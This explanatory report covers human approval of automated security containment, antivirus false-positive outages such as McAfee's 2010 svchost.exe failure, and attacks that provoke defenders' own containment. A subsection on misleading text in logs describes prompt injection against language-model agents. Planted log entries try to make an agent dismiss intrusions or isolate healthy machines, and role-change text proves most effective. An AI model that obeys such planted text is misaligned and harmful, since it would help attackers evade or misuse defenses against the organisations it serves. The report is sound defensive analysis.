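Sending analysts fewer requests helps more than asking them to concentrate harder. If 150 of the 200 requests concern ordinary laptops, and their alarms are strong enough to justify immediate isolation, the software can isolate them without approval. The analyst then has 9.6 minutes for each of the other 50.

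### What an approver needs in order to refuse

The two names in LimaCharlie's message give an approver no grounds to refuse. A useful request also includes the evidence, the machine's role, the effect of isolating it and someone to call.

How the software presents evidence affects how accurately people judge alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with an AI's advice. They were right 65 percent of the time when the advice came with only a confidence bar, and 71 percent with a short written explanation. They were right 78 percent of the time when the screen showed what would have changed the AI's answer, for example that the alert would matter less if the address were not on a list of known threats. With a confidence bar and an explanation they could open, they were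 right 82 percent of the time, but the difference between the last two designs was not statistically significant.

The novices tended to trust fluent explanations too much, which is a reason to be cautious about requests that lead with an AI model's summary, as Elastic's sample message does. Rajhans suggests also including evidence against the proposal. For the Mimikatz alert, that might be a note that the company has hired penetration testers this week.

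Knowing a machine's role can settle a case at once. When an alarm reported a machine probing the network, the company's database identified the machine as its own security scanner, and all 12 analysts in the European SOC correctly dismissed the alarm. In other cases the analysts complained of missing information, such as what a system was for. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the database, but they couldn't find it in time, so the playbook should look it up and put it in the request. Many companies lack good records, however. In the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, the most common complaint, raised by 71 percent of analysts and 60 percent of managers, was that staff couldn't see all of the organization's devices and networks.

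The approval request needs a separate line for the effect of the action, because an approver can be right that an attack is real and still wrong to isolate the order server at noon. That line could state what an hour's outage costs and how long a restart takes. People in the experiments described here judged only whether an alarm was real, so the results don't show how well approvers weigh the effects of an action.

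Finally, the approver needs to be able to call the owner of the system involved. Alahmadi and colleagues report that analysts at one SOC spent time investigating strange traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team, which sat next to them, didn't recognize it either. The person who had installed the tool could have explained the traffic in one call.

Playbooks often leave this information out. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) asked 12 professionals to write two playbooks each. Expert reviewers judged 11 of the 24 too vague to use, and most lacked at least some essential contacts. Four relied too heavily on automation. Several would have disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could have locked out the administrators needed to stop it.

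The team then tried two of the best playbooks in unannounced exercises at a working SOC. Two experienced analysts noticed the first simulated attack within 12 minutes. A junior analyst missed the same alert at least 19 times over two weeks, partly because the dashboard was new and the playbook didn't show what an alert would look like. The SOC added step-by-step instructions and lists of whom to tell, and encouraged juniors to ask for help. In the last exercise, the junior analyst and a new hire noticed the attack within five minutes. With so few people and so many changes at once, it is unclear which change helped most.

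### Signs that approval has become nominal

A company can look for nominal approval in its own records. Two signs are that approvers almost never refuse and that they answer within seconds of opening a request, without looking at the evidence. The company should measure response time from when the approver opens the request, since an approver may spend only three seconds on a request that waited nine minutes in the queue. A fast answer is sometimes fine, as when the approver has just dealt with an identical case, so a pattern across many approvals is stronger evidence than one fast answer.

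The clearest sign that approvers aren't exercising judgment is that their refusals are unrelated to what investigators find later. In Bono's trial, analysts refused 46 percent of the mistaken "malicious" verdicts and 12 percent of the correct ones, so they were exercising some judgment. If the two rates had been equal, refusing the same number of verdicts at random would have worked just as well.

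These checks require better records than many playbooks keep. Tines, which sells software for such workflows, recommends saving the evidence as it stood when the approver decided, the approver's name, and whether they agreed with the software. Rajhans would also record which explanations the approver opened. Requiring approvers to write a one-line reason would also help, since repeating "looks suspicious" for 50 approvals in a row suggests that they aren't checking.

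### Telling good proposals from careless approval

A low refusal rate may mean that the software makes good proposals or that approvers miss the bad ones. Suppose two companies each refuse two of 200 requests. Each then has an experienced analyst investigate 50 randomly chosen approvals, without the time pressure of the original decision. If the first company finds no mistakes, its software's proposals are probably good, although zero out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent. If the second finds 15 mistakes, its approvers are letting bad proposals through. At 15 minutes per case, the review takes 12.5 hours, which is manageable once a quarter. The companies should also investigate refused requests to learn which refusals let an attack continue.

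Review can't show whether the first company's approvers would notice a rare bad proposal, because they may not have seen one. The company can find out by planting false requests. Bono's method is a good model. The tester attaches a plausible argument for containment to a real but harmless case, and makes sure the available evidence is enough to expose the mistake. Approving a planted request must not isolate anything that people are using. The test should also include realistic attacks, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

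An easier kind of test checks only whether people are reading, so an approver with poor judgment could still pass it. In the experiment on login alarms, two of the 52 alarms included instructions to choose a specific answer, and one participant got one of them wrong.

For an analyst who handles 200 requests a day, five days a week, ten planted requests a week would add 1 percent to the workload. But it would take more than a week to measure an approver's accuracy, because one who refuses eight out of ten planted mistakes might have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. Stevens and colleagues arranged their exercises with the SOC's leaders, who agreed not to use the results in performance reviews. The same promise would make sense here, because approvers who fear punishment for missing a planted request may start refusing real ones.

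If approvers catch the planted mistakes and review finds almost no mistakes in the real proposals, the company can consider letting the software act without approval while still reviewing a sample of its actions. If approvers miss the planted mistakes and the real proposals are often wrong, removing the approval step would save time, but the software would still carry out bad proposals. The company should first improve the detection rule or the information in the approval requests.

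## What happens when security tools act against legitimate software?

Antivirus software normally deletes or quarantines a file it flags as malicious at once, so no one has a chance to refuse the action. EDR software often does the same. Both rely on signatures, which are descriptions of malicious files or behavior. Vendors keep updating these signatures, and computers usually install the updates automatically.

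A signature that mistakenly matches part of Windows can disable thousands of computers within hours, though few people notice when one matches an obscure harmless program.

### From a new signature to a broken computer

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a set of signatures numbered 5958. McAfee designed one of them to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a, but on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, it also matched svchost.exe, a system program that many legitimate programs use. McAfee's software tried to destroy or quarantine svchost.exe, and the computer then restarted repeatedly or lost its network connection (Krebs on Security, 2010).

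The McAfee management server that companies could use to distribute signatures seems to have spread the faulty one faster, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010). It couldn't repair the broken computers because they were no longer on the network. Staff usually had to start each computer in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows), copy a correction onto it, and restore svchost.exe if it was missing. One reader of Bruneau's page expected to have to walk to 1,000 computers with a USB stick.

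By 1:56 p.m. Eastern time, just under five hours after the release, McAfee had removed the file from its corporate download servers. This spared computers that hadn't yet installed it but didn't help those that had. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reported that several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries. At the University of Michigan's medical school, 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed, according to Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs*. The head of a computer forensics company estimated that each machine would take 30 minutes of manual work. At that rate, the medical school needed 4,000 hours, or about two years for one full-time technician.

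### Four more outages

The table compares McAfee's outage with four others. It leaves out the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed computers without wrongly detecting anything.

| Vendor and date | What the software removed | Computers affected | Time until the vendor withdrew or corrected the rule | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, May 2007 | Two Windows system files | At most 50,000, by Symantec's estimate | About 13.5 hours | Copy the files back from a Windows CD |
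| McAfee, April 2010 | svchost.exe | Perhaps 300,000, an outside guess | Just under 5 hours | Mostly by hand at each computer |
| Sophos, September 2012 | Its own updater and those of other programs | 35 percent of Sophos users in South Africa, by a partner's estimate | Same day | Turn off part of the protection, then update |
| Webroot, April 2017 | Harmless applications | No reliable count | 13 minutes | Restore the applications from quarantine |
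| Microsoft, January 2023 | Shortcuts to programs | No reliable count | About a day | Recreate many of the shortcuts |

Symantec's signature misidentified the files netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll as malware, but only in certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. Affected computers kept working until users restarted them, then showed only a blue error screen, according to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007). Estimates of the number affected range from 7,000 to millions, according to Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers*. The low figure seems to count only people who asked one Chinese security company for help, which would exclude anyone who went elsewhere or didn't ask for help.

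Sophos Anti-Virus disabled the program that would have fetched the fix for its own error. AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012) passed on recovery instructions that included turning off the scanner that checks files as they open, so that computers could receive the fix. Nearly two months later, Ryerson University was still looking for computers that hadn't recovered, according to its *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012).

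A Webroot rule that was live for only 13 minutes quarantined applications that customers needed, and the company was still working on a repair the next day (Webroot, 2017).

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

These mistakes are still common, although published accounts of recent ones describe them as doing less damage than McAfee's did. Trend Micro blocked Windows Update programs (Trend Micro, 2025). York University (2025) reported that a Microsoft Defender update caused false alarms across its computers in November and may have stopped some webcams from working. In May 2026, N-able's *Advisory* (2026) warned that a new version of SentinelOne, an EDR product, was flagging files from its own previous version as ransomware.

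A SentinelOne incident on February 2, 2026 is closer to the containment decisions that SOCs face. An outside file-reputation service had classified a harmless file as malicious. SentinelOne's software then cut computers off the network for some customers who had turned on automatic enforcement, according to the company's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026). SentinelOne corrected the rating and set all its customers' software to ignore the file. It declared the incident over less than four hours after its first public notice, but doesn't say how many computers the software isolated.

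### A scan during a heart procedure

Security software can also interrupt important work without misidentifying anything. For example, on February 8, 2016, a monitor called Merge Hemo went black during a heart catheterization, a procedure in which doctors guide a thin tube into the heart. The patient stayed sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the program, and the team then completed the procedure, according to the HIPAA Journal (2016).

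The monitor failed during heart surgery because an antivirus scan ran every hour, against the manufacturer's recommendation, according to a report quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*. Softpedia explains that Merge Healthcare, which made the monitor, investigated the failure and filed the report itself, so it had a reason to blame the hospital's settings. The US Food and Drug Administration only released the report, although IBTimes UK attributes the finding to an investigation by the agency.

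If Merge is right, the hospital could have avoided the interruption by using the recommended settings. Asking a nurse to approve a scan every hour would have been worse, since the requests would also interrupt procedures.

### A thousand mistakes in one hour

Microsoft reports 99 percent precision for its automatic containment, but accuracy figures like this are averages. Suppose a product takes 100,000 actions a year and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its precision is 99 percent whether the mistakes happen one at a time for unrelated reasons or all in the same hour because of one bad signature. In the second case, the errors are correlated, meaning that when one occurs, others are more likely.

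The difference matters to a help desk. Suppose a company has five technicians, and each repair takes 30 minutes. If 1,000 independent mistakes are spread over 250 working days, the technicians repair four computers a day, which takes two hours of work in total. Each user waits about half an hour, so the company loses 500 hours of work over the year, which costs $30,000 at the earlier rate of $60 an hour.

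If all 1,000 computers break in the same hour, the repairs still take 500 hours of labor. But five technicians can fix only ten computers an hour, so they need 100 working hours, or 12.5 eight-hour days. The average user waits about 50 working hours, and the company loses 50,000 hours of work, worth $3 million. The lost work costs 100 times as much for the same number of mistakes. A real company would hire extra technicians and lend out spare computers, which would reduce the difference but not remove it.

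A shared cause can also make recovery easier. One correction can fix every computer that a faulty signature broke, while independent mistakes may each need a separate diagnosis. If the computers are online, the vendor can send the correction to all of them at once, as SentinelOne did in February. Host isolation is easier to reverse remotely than the deletion of a system file, because an isolated computer normally keeps its link to the security console. McAfee's customers mostly had to visit each machine because the machines had lost their network connections.

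The vendor's own systems may also fail because so many people need help at once. On the day of McAfee's outage, heavy traffic took down its main support forum. SentinelOne warned customers that its console might be slow while their computers fetched the correction, when analysts would have been using the console to check for mistaken isolations.

Averages across customers can be just as misleading. McAfee told reporters that the bad signature had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. McAfee claimed 60 million business users, and half a percent of that is 300,000, which matches the highest guess from outside the company. But at the Michigan medical school, the share was 32 percent. Organizations tend to run the same version of Windows on many computers,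 so a signature that fails on one is likely to fail on the rest.

The number of false alarms in a laboratory test also does not measure how much harm they could cause. A product that wrongly flags ten obscure programs would get a worse count than one that wrongly flags only svchost.exe, a core Windows process. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that a single false positive can sometimes cause data loss or make a system unavailable.

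Independent mistakes would hardly ever trigger a rate cap. If 1,000 mistakes are spread over 2,000 working hours, one happens every two hours on average, and ten would almost never happen in the same hour. But a cap is harder to apply to a faulty signature than to a faulty playbook rule, because an antivirus program acts on the computer it runs on, where it may delete only one file. Each computer would have to check a company-wide count before removing a file. That would be reasonable for Windows system files, but it would slow the removal of ordinary malware.

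### What customer approval could have stopped

Customers had usually pre-authorized the action that caused the damage. In 2023, Microsoft Defender mistakenly deleted Start menu shortcuts under a rule called "Block Win32 API calls from Office macro", which was meant to stop small programs inside Office documents from doing dangerous things. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the mistake affected only customers who had set the rule to block. They had agreed to the rule's purpose but not to the deletion of their shortcuts, and Microsoft could change what the rule matched.

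Requiring approval for each deletion might have helped more. A setting like Microsoft's "semi" level for core Windows folders would have covered the files that McAfee's and Symantec's products wrongly removed. The approver would still have had to recognize the mistake, and an alarm about svchost.exe is plausible because malware often hides inside it. Hundreds of identical requests might suggest a faulty signature, but they could also mean a real virus was spreading quickly.

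People added to the disruption caused by a Microsoft Defender error that began on April 30, 2026. Defender wrongly flagged DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to check that websites and programs are genuine, and removed them from some computers. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that some organizations mistook the alerts for real infections and rebuilt entire systems. An approver who believed the same alerts would have approved removing the certificates.

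Antivirus software must also either block or allow access to a suspect file while it waits for someone to approve the file's removal. McAfee's software showed users a message that it had denied access to svchost.exe because it could not clean the file. Blocking a file that Windows needs may make the computer fail before anyone answers the request, but allowing access can let real malware keep running.

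A customer could instead require approval for each new set of signatures. An administrator couldn't identify the faulty signature by reading the list, but the delay would help. A company that held every Webroot rule for an hour would have avoided the 2017 outage even if nobody had looked at the rule. It would have needed to wait five hours to avoid McAfee's and more than 13 to avoid Symantec's. Waiting works only because other customers install the update first and discover the problem. If every customer waited five hours, the vendor would hear about the mistake five hours later.

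### Testing signatures before release

Vendors test new signatures against collections of files known to be harmless. This should catch a signature that matches a standard Windows file, so the large outages usually involve a testing failure too. McAfee had recently changed its test environment, which let the faulty signature through. Sophos had a 12-step testing procedure, but according to Softpedia it failed because an analyst wrote the rule incorrectly, a colleague missed the error in review, someone misread the test results, and the test environments did not match. These four failures may not have been independent, since a person who expects later steps to catch any mistake may check less carefully.

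Test collections also have gaps. Symantec's signature failed only on particular Chinese versions of Windows, so a test on an English version could have missed the error. Vendors are even less likely to have copies of specialized software. The SANS Internet Storm Center published an account from a medical facility where Sophos had removed a file from the facility's electronic health records program. The program then crashed whenever staff tried to open it, which the writer considered a threat to patients' safety.

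Sometimes legitimate software changes after a security vendor has tested a signature. On June 13, 2025, a Bitdefender signature written for an old malware family called Poweliks matched a new script from Microsoft. In July 2026, Apple released a version of macOS in which SentinelOne flagged basic system programs as malware, including the one that handles logins. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) advised companies to delay installing the update. To prevent such mistakes, security vendors have to retest old signatures whenever Microsoft or Apple changes its software, preferably on prerelease versions.

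### Sending signatures to a few machines first

In a staged rollout, the vendor or customer installs an update on a few machines first, and on the rest only if those keep working. One reader of Bruneau's page kept a group of test computers that received McAfee's signatures before the rest of the company, and wrote that this had "served us well". That is only an anecdote, but McAfee's fault would have been easy to see on any test computer with the affected version of Windows.

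A vendor needs a large first group of computers to catch rarer faults. Suppose a signature breaks one computer in 200. If the vendor sends it to 100 randomly chosen computers, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them breaks. With 1,000 computers, that chance falls below 1 percent, and the vendor can expect about five to break.

The vendor must then notice those five. A computer that has lost its network can't report a problem, and five silent machines out of 1,000 could be closed laptops. A sudden rise in detections of the same file is a better signal, because computers may report the detections before they fail. In June 2025, Bitdefender's monitoring detected such a rise at 00:35 UTC, according to the company's *False positive detection for powershell scripts* (2025). Engineers found the cause at 02:50 and released a correction at 03:58. Automatically suspending the signature at the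 first spike could have saved more than three hours, but it would also have suspended protection if the spike had been a real outbreak.

The waiting time between stages matters too. Symantec's mistake did its worst damage only after a restart, so an hour of normal operation would have been little evidence that the release was safe. A staged release of signatures wouldn't have helped with Apple's update, because the detection was already on the computers when Apple changed its software.

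### Getting the files back

During the Sophos outage, administrators who had chosen quarantine could restore the missing updater files from the central console, while those who had chosen deletion were worse off, according to 404 Tech Support (2012). But quarantine doesn't prevent an outage. McAfee's customers reported the same failures whether svchost.exe was quarantined or gone.

Automatic restoration saves the most work if the computer can still receive it. Microsoft's correction in January 2023 stopped further deletions but did not bring the shortcuts back, and its separate recovery script restored only some of them (Directions on Microsoft, 2023). In the 2026 certificate incident, the corrected update was also supposed to restore the certificates (Hanspal, 2026, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*). Restricting automatic updates can keep out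 a faulty signature, but it can also delay the correction. Organizations that restrict them had to check by hand, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware*.

Recovery has to start on the machine if the computer has lost its network connection. Antivirus software could keep its previous signatures so that, if Windows fails to start after an update, it can revert to them and restore the quarantined file. Malware might cause a crash to get itself released, so the software should restore only files it can verify as genuine parts of Windows.

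### Does staging leave computers unprotected?

Some people in the industry accept occasional outages as a consequence of fast protection. After Symantec's mistake, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin called occasional false positives "inevitable" because vendors have to respond quickly to new malware. Ryerson University's *Sohpos Anti Virus Software* (2012) asked users to be patient during the Sophos outage, arguing that automatic updates provide valuable protection despite some risk of interruption.

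Microsoft had a good reason to hurry in the certificate incident. After a security breach, DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates, including several connected with a malware campaign. Microsoft added the new detection to protect customers quickly. Waiting a day would have given criminals another day to use those certificates where other defenses didn't catch them.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it lets through. Suppose the company with 1,000 computers expects one $3 million outage every ten years, or an average loss of $300,000 a year. If holding signatures for several hours prevented all such outages, and each extra infection cost $60,000, the delay would pay for itself as long as it led to fewer than five extra infections a year. This calculation counts only attacks that succeed because of the delay, not every attack the new signatures would have detected. The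 numbers are invented, and few companies could estimate theirs well.

Vendors could also send a new signature to all computers immediately but let it only raise alerts until it has run without trouble for a few hours. Alerts can do harm too, as the needless rebuilding after the certificate alerts shows, so the message would have to make clear that the signature is new and on trial.

A better compromise may be for antivirus software to immediately block a program that has just arrived and that few other computers have, but wait before removing one that has been on most of the company's computers for months. That delay would have protected svchost.exe and the two files that Symantec removed. It would work least well when an attacker had tampered with widely used software at its source, because the malicious version would then be on most of the computers too.

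## Can an attacker turn automated containment against the defender?

The outages in the previous section were accidents, but an attacker could cause one on purpose. If outsiders can influence the signal that triggers automated containment, they can choose when it starts. Researchers call the result a self-inflicted denial of service, because the target's own defenses make a system unavailable to the people who need it.

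MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a catalogue of attack patterns, describes one version of this, in which an attacker gets someone else's account locked. The problem is hard to fix because the attacker exploits a security feature that is working as its designers intended.

The detection rule in LimaCharlie's tutorial has the same weakness. Anyone can trigger the rule by persuading an employee to open a harmless program called mimikatz.exe, and only the approval gate would then keep the employee's laptop online.

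### Forged traffic

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address that the sender can forge. Software that blocks an address after receiving suspicious packets may therefore block someone who never sent them.

In October 2024, someone attacked Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers (relays) that hides who is visiting which website. Tor community member gus (2024) explains in *Defending the Tor network* that the attacker scanned many computers using packets forged to look as if they came from Tor relays. Some of the scanned networks automatically sent complaints to the companies hosting the relays. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), hosting companies usually take a server down after a few such complaints, mostly without any appeal.

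The attack took a few relays offline temporarily and didn't affect Tor's users. Investigators found and shut down the source on November 7, which was 18 days after the first complaints, though some relay operators reported forged traffic after that date. A company that had sent many of the complaints later wrote that it saw a need for a quick way to identify forged addresses, according to *Re* (2024), a message on a Tor mailing list.

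A simple check, counting only completed two-way connections, could have prevented many of the complaints against the relays. A forger normally can't complete such a connection, because replies to a forged packet go to the real owner of the address. Yet the complaints that Osservatorio Nessuno describes alleged repeated failed logins, which require a completed connection.

*Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar weakness in national censorship systems. Some of these systems temporarily block traffic between two computers after one appears to request forbidden content. An attacker can forge such a request to block traffic between two computers that have done nothing wrong. When the researchers used Iran's censorship system, the attack worked against victims in all 17 places they tested, according to a summary by Lantern. An attacker could maintain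 the block by triggering it again before it expired. Lantern adds that censors could remove the weakness by checking that packets belong to a genuine connection. The same check would help a company whose firewall blocks addresses automatically.

### Failed logins

Many organizations lock an account after several wrong passwords, which stops guessing but also lets a stranger lock out the account's owner. In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues tested this at a multinational company with its consent. They locked a test account through two login services, using only public information and very little traffic. The company confirmed that it had no defense against such an attack.

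They then looked for similar login services at other organizations, without trying to lock any accounts. They found such services at 77 percent of the 1,000 large US companies they checked and 58 percent of 1,066 universities. These organizations were exposed, but an attack might not have succeeded at all of them because the rules for locking accounts vary.

Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, doesn't prevent these lockouts. The login system Liu and colleagues studied asks for the code only after a correct password, so wrong passwords still lock the account. The researchers instead propose counting failures separately for logins that show some sign of being genuine, such as coming from an employee's home network, so that a stranger's failures don't use up the employee's attempts.

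Microsoft's cloud login service similarly counts failed logins from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. The first lockout lasts one minute, and later ones last longer. Microsoft doesn't guarantee that a genuine user will never be locked out, and an employee traveling during an attack is probably at the greatest risk.

Lockouts have also caused real outages. In 2017, IBM's X-Force security research team investigated several incidents in which malware called QakBot locked hundreds to thousands of employees out of their companies' networks. QakBot steals from business bank accounts, and it was guessing passwords to spread to more machines. The lockouts were a by-product of this guessing, and probably an unwelcome one for the criminals, because locking out so many employees makes an infection easy to notice.

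### Harmless files that look malicious

Many antivirus signatures are just short patterns of data. If an attacker can get such a pattern into a harmless file, the antivirus software may remove the file.

Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, tested one open-source and four commercial antivirus scanners. They worked out which patterns the scanners looked for and placed them in harmless programs, where the patterns did nothing. The scanners flagged 68 percent of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 23 percent for one product to 95 percent for another. The product with the lowest rate apparently checked whether the pattern made sense where it appeared.

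In three demonstrations, the researchers used a scanner to remove the record of a password-guessing attack, delete a user's email and block access to a browser's saved logins. They recommend tying each signature to particular file types and listing files that the scanner must not quarantine.

Bar and Cohen (2024), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, showed that an outsider could turn automated containment against the defender over the internet without logging in. In their demonstrations, Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's software deleted server logs and entire databases. SafeBreach, the researchers' employer, warned that many major websites could be vulnerable.

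Microsoft released a fix in April 2023 and another in December, after the researchers had bypassed the first. They also bypassed the second, and listed more attacks that still worked than attacks it had stopped. The second fix, meant to prevent false containment, also created an exception for some database files, which the researchers could use to hide known malware from Defender.

Microsoft replied that it had improved its detection and exceptions, and that customers could turn off automatic actions. It considered its approach a good balance. Kaspersky said the problem wasn't a security vulnerability, but planned some improvements.

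Another kind of attack makes antivirus software delete a file other than the one it flagged. RACK911 Labs' *Exploiting (Almost) Every Antivirus Software* traces this to the short gap between detecting a file and removing it. Yair's *Aikido: Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers* (2022) demonstrated such an attack, which worked on six of 11 products, according to The Hacker News (2022). The attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer but needs only an ordinary user's permissions, because the antivirus software does the deleting and can delete almost anything. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG released fixes. This software flaw was more ordinary than the one Bar and Cohen exploited, which comes from how scanners recognize malware.

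### Misleading text in logs

A language-model agent that investigates alerts has to read logs, and outsiders write some of the text in them. *LogJack* (2026), which tests agents on manipulated cloud logs, points out that when a user's input causes an error, the software usually records that input. An attacker can use this to plant text that the agent may treat as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The text might lead the agent to dismiss a real intrusion or contain a healthy machine.

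*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on three tasks: classifying logs, summarizing them and recommending a response. Text that simply told the model to ignore its instructions didn't work. Text that tried to give the model a different role was the most effective at making it misclassify logs. Summaries were much easier to manipulate than classifications or recommendations. This is a problem for approval gates because the approver often reads a summary. Newer and larger models may behave differently.

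In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that looks for planted instructions before the agent reads a log. A language model without the filter recognized 25 percent of 200 manipulated inputs, while the system with the filter caught 94.5 percent and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per input rose from 0.31 to 14 seconds, which hardly matters when the alternative is waiting minutes for an analyst.

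The remaining 5.5 percent matters more, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.5 percent chance of passing the filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 68 percent chance of passing it at least once. Text that passed would still have to get the agent to act on it.

The researchers also sent 54 staged alerts to a working system, and the agent proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, including after an alert with planted text. It chose the wrong target once, and four times it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling an account. The system held every proposal for approval and carried out none. The agent seems to have made the five errors without an attacker causing them, so the exercise provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause a false containment. The design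 also limits the agent to a fixed set of actions, but that doesn't prevent it from choosing the wrong address to block.

### How many real attacks are public?

The attack on Tor is the only case described here in which someone clearly set out to cause an outage by triggering other people's defenses, and it did little lasting damage. QakBot's lockouts were a by-product. In 2014, Microsoft's antivirus software removed a copy of the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of Bitcoin transactions, because it contained the signature of an old virus. Wressnegger and colleagues could not tell whether that was an attack. The deletions by Bar, Cohen and Yair and the manipulation of language models were researchers' demonstrations.

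Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not recognize them. A company whose antivirus software deleted a database would probably suspect a faulty signature first and might never look for an attacker.

Criminals attack security software, but in the best-documented recent cases they seem to have wanted to take over computers or weaken their protection, not to cause an outage. In April 2026, attackers used three newly published flaws in Microsoft Defender. Two gave an intruder more control of the computer and one blocked Defender's updates, according to The Hacker News (2026). SOCRadar's *BlueHammer, RedSun, and UnDefend* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later flagged one of the first two as used in ransomware campaigns. These attacks are only weak evidence of what criminals prefer, since the attackers were using whatever flaws an anonymous researcher had published.

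### When does provoking containment pay?

An intruder who provokes containment risks being discovered, so the outage has to be worth more to the intruder than staying hidden. Suppose a ransomware group expects to make $200,000 from its secret access to a company, and provoking the software into isolating the order server has a 50 percent chance of exposing the group. That puts the group's expected cost at $100,000. In the earlier example, mistakenly isolating that server costs the company $90,000, so the group would lose money on average even if it could extort the full amount.

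An outsider with no access has nothing to lose by being noticed. Forging traffic or entering wrong passwords takes little effort, so triggering containment this way can make sense for a saboteur, a rival or someone who wants to censor a website. Their incentive depends on how much false containment costs the target (F in the earlier formula). Few people would go to much trouble to cost a company $300 by getting one laptop isolated.

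Provoking containment can also help an intruder stay hidden. Removing the record of a password-guessing attack destroys evidence, and locking administrators' accounts keeps out the people who would respond. A company should therefore count lost evidence and a slower response as part of F.

Forged alarms also lower p, the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose a rule for the order server fires ten times a year and eight of the alarms are real. Then p is 80 percent, above the 75 percent threshold for isolating the server without approval. One forged alarm a year lowers p to 73 percent, and waiting for a person to approve becomes the better choice. Automatic containment is much harder to exploit where a mistaken isolation does little harm. For a laptop, the threshold is about 5 percent, so if a laptop rule fires ten times a year and five of the alarms are real, an attacker would have to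 forge more than 95 alarms a year to push p below it.

### What the safeguards cost

The most effective safeguard is to require evidence from a source that the attacker doesn't control. In the Tor case, traffic at most of the accused relays showed that they had made no such connections. Two security products that read the same evidence don't meet this requirement. Wressnegger and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of the signatures they derived overlapped fully with another vendor's, which suggests that a second scanner would still expose most planted patterns. But an attacker could plant one pattern for each scanner, and Bar and Cohen found a single pattern that both Defender and Kaspersky flagged. Checking something outside the file, such as whether any program has tried to run it, would be better.

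Requiring a second source makes the software miss some attacks or respond to them later. Suppose the second source confirms 80 percent of real attacks on the order server and no forged ones, and unconfirmed alerts go to an analyst. If the analyst takes 20 minutes and a real attack does $30,000 of damage in that time, the requirement costs an average of $6,000 per real attack. A provoked outage costs $90,000, so the requirement saves money if it prevents more than one provoked outage for every 15 real attacks. On a weekend when nobody would answer and an attack could do $2 million of damage, it would save money only if it prevented more than four provoked outages for every real attack.

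Blocks that expire limit the damage from a single provocation, but the attacker can trigger another block, as in the censorship research. A real attacker can also wait for the block to end. Making each repeated block longer, as Microsoft does with lockouts, slows a persistent password guesser but also lets someone who wants to cause an outage make it last longer.

A company can also limit what each action affects. For example, it could block a suspicious address only from the login page, so that a customer wrongly blocked can still read the rest of the website. However, a real attacker at that address can still attack the rest of the site.

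Exempting some systems or accounts from containment, as a never-contain list does, has a similar drawback. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* explains that the company's products never lock certain administrator accounts, so that nobody can shut the administrators out. Attackers can then keep guessing the passwords for those accounts, so the accounts need stronger protection of another kind.

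An intruder can also exploit rate caps. If the software may isolate at most ten machines an hour, an intruder could provoke ten harmless isolations and then attack an eleventh machine, which would stay online until a person stepped in. The company should treat reaching the cap as a possible sign of an attack, not only of a faulty rule.

### Does a human gate help?

A person helps most by getting information that the attacker couldn't forge. In a reply to the post by gus, a relay operator wrote that one internet provider had asked questions before acting, while another had shut down a relay immediately. Asking helped because the operator could check what the relay had actually sent.

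An approver who sees only the forged evidence may be fooled, just as the software was. The planted mistakes in Bono's trial often fooled analysts too. If a language model summarizes the logs, the approver should also see the original entries.

An attacker can also overwhelm the approver with requests. In the exercise by Koutidis and colleagues, a single simulated password-guessing attack led to 36 separate proposals to block the same address. At 2.4 minutes each, the proposals would take an analyst almost an hour and a half. The researchers' system can limit repeated actions against the same target, and combining the proposals into one request would leave the analyst with one decision.

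A flood of requests about many different machines is harder to handle. Suppose an attacker triggers 100 requests in an hour, each for a different machine, and the analyst can review only 25 before the rest expire. If the playbook isolates machines when nobody answers, the attacker gets 75 of them taken offline. If it leaves them online, the attacker can use the flood to hide a real intrusion, because the request about it has only a 25 percent chance of review if the analyst picks at random. An attacker who knows the default can choose whichever attack works against it.

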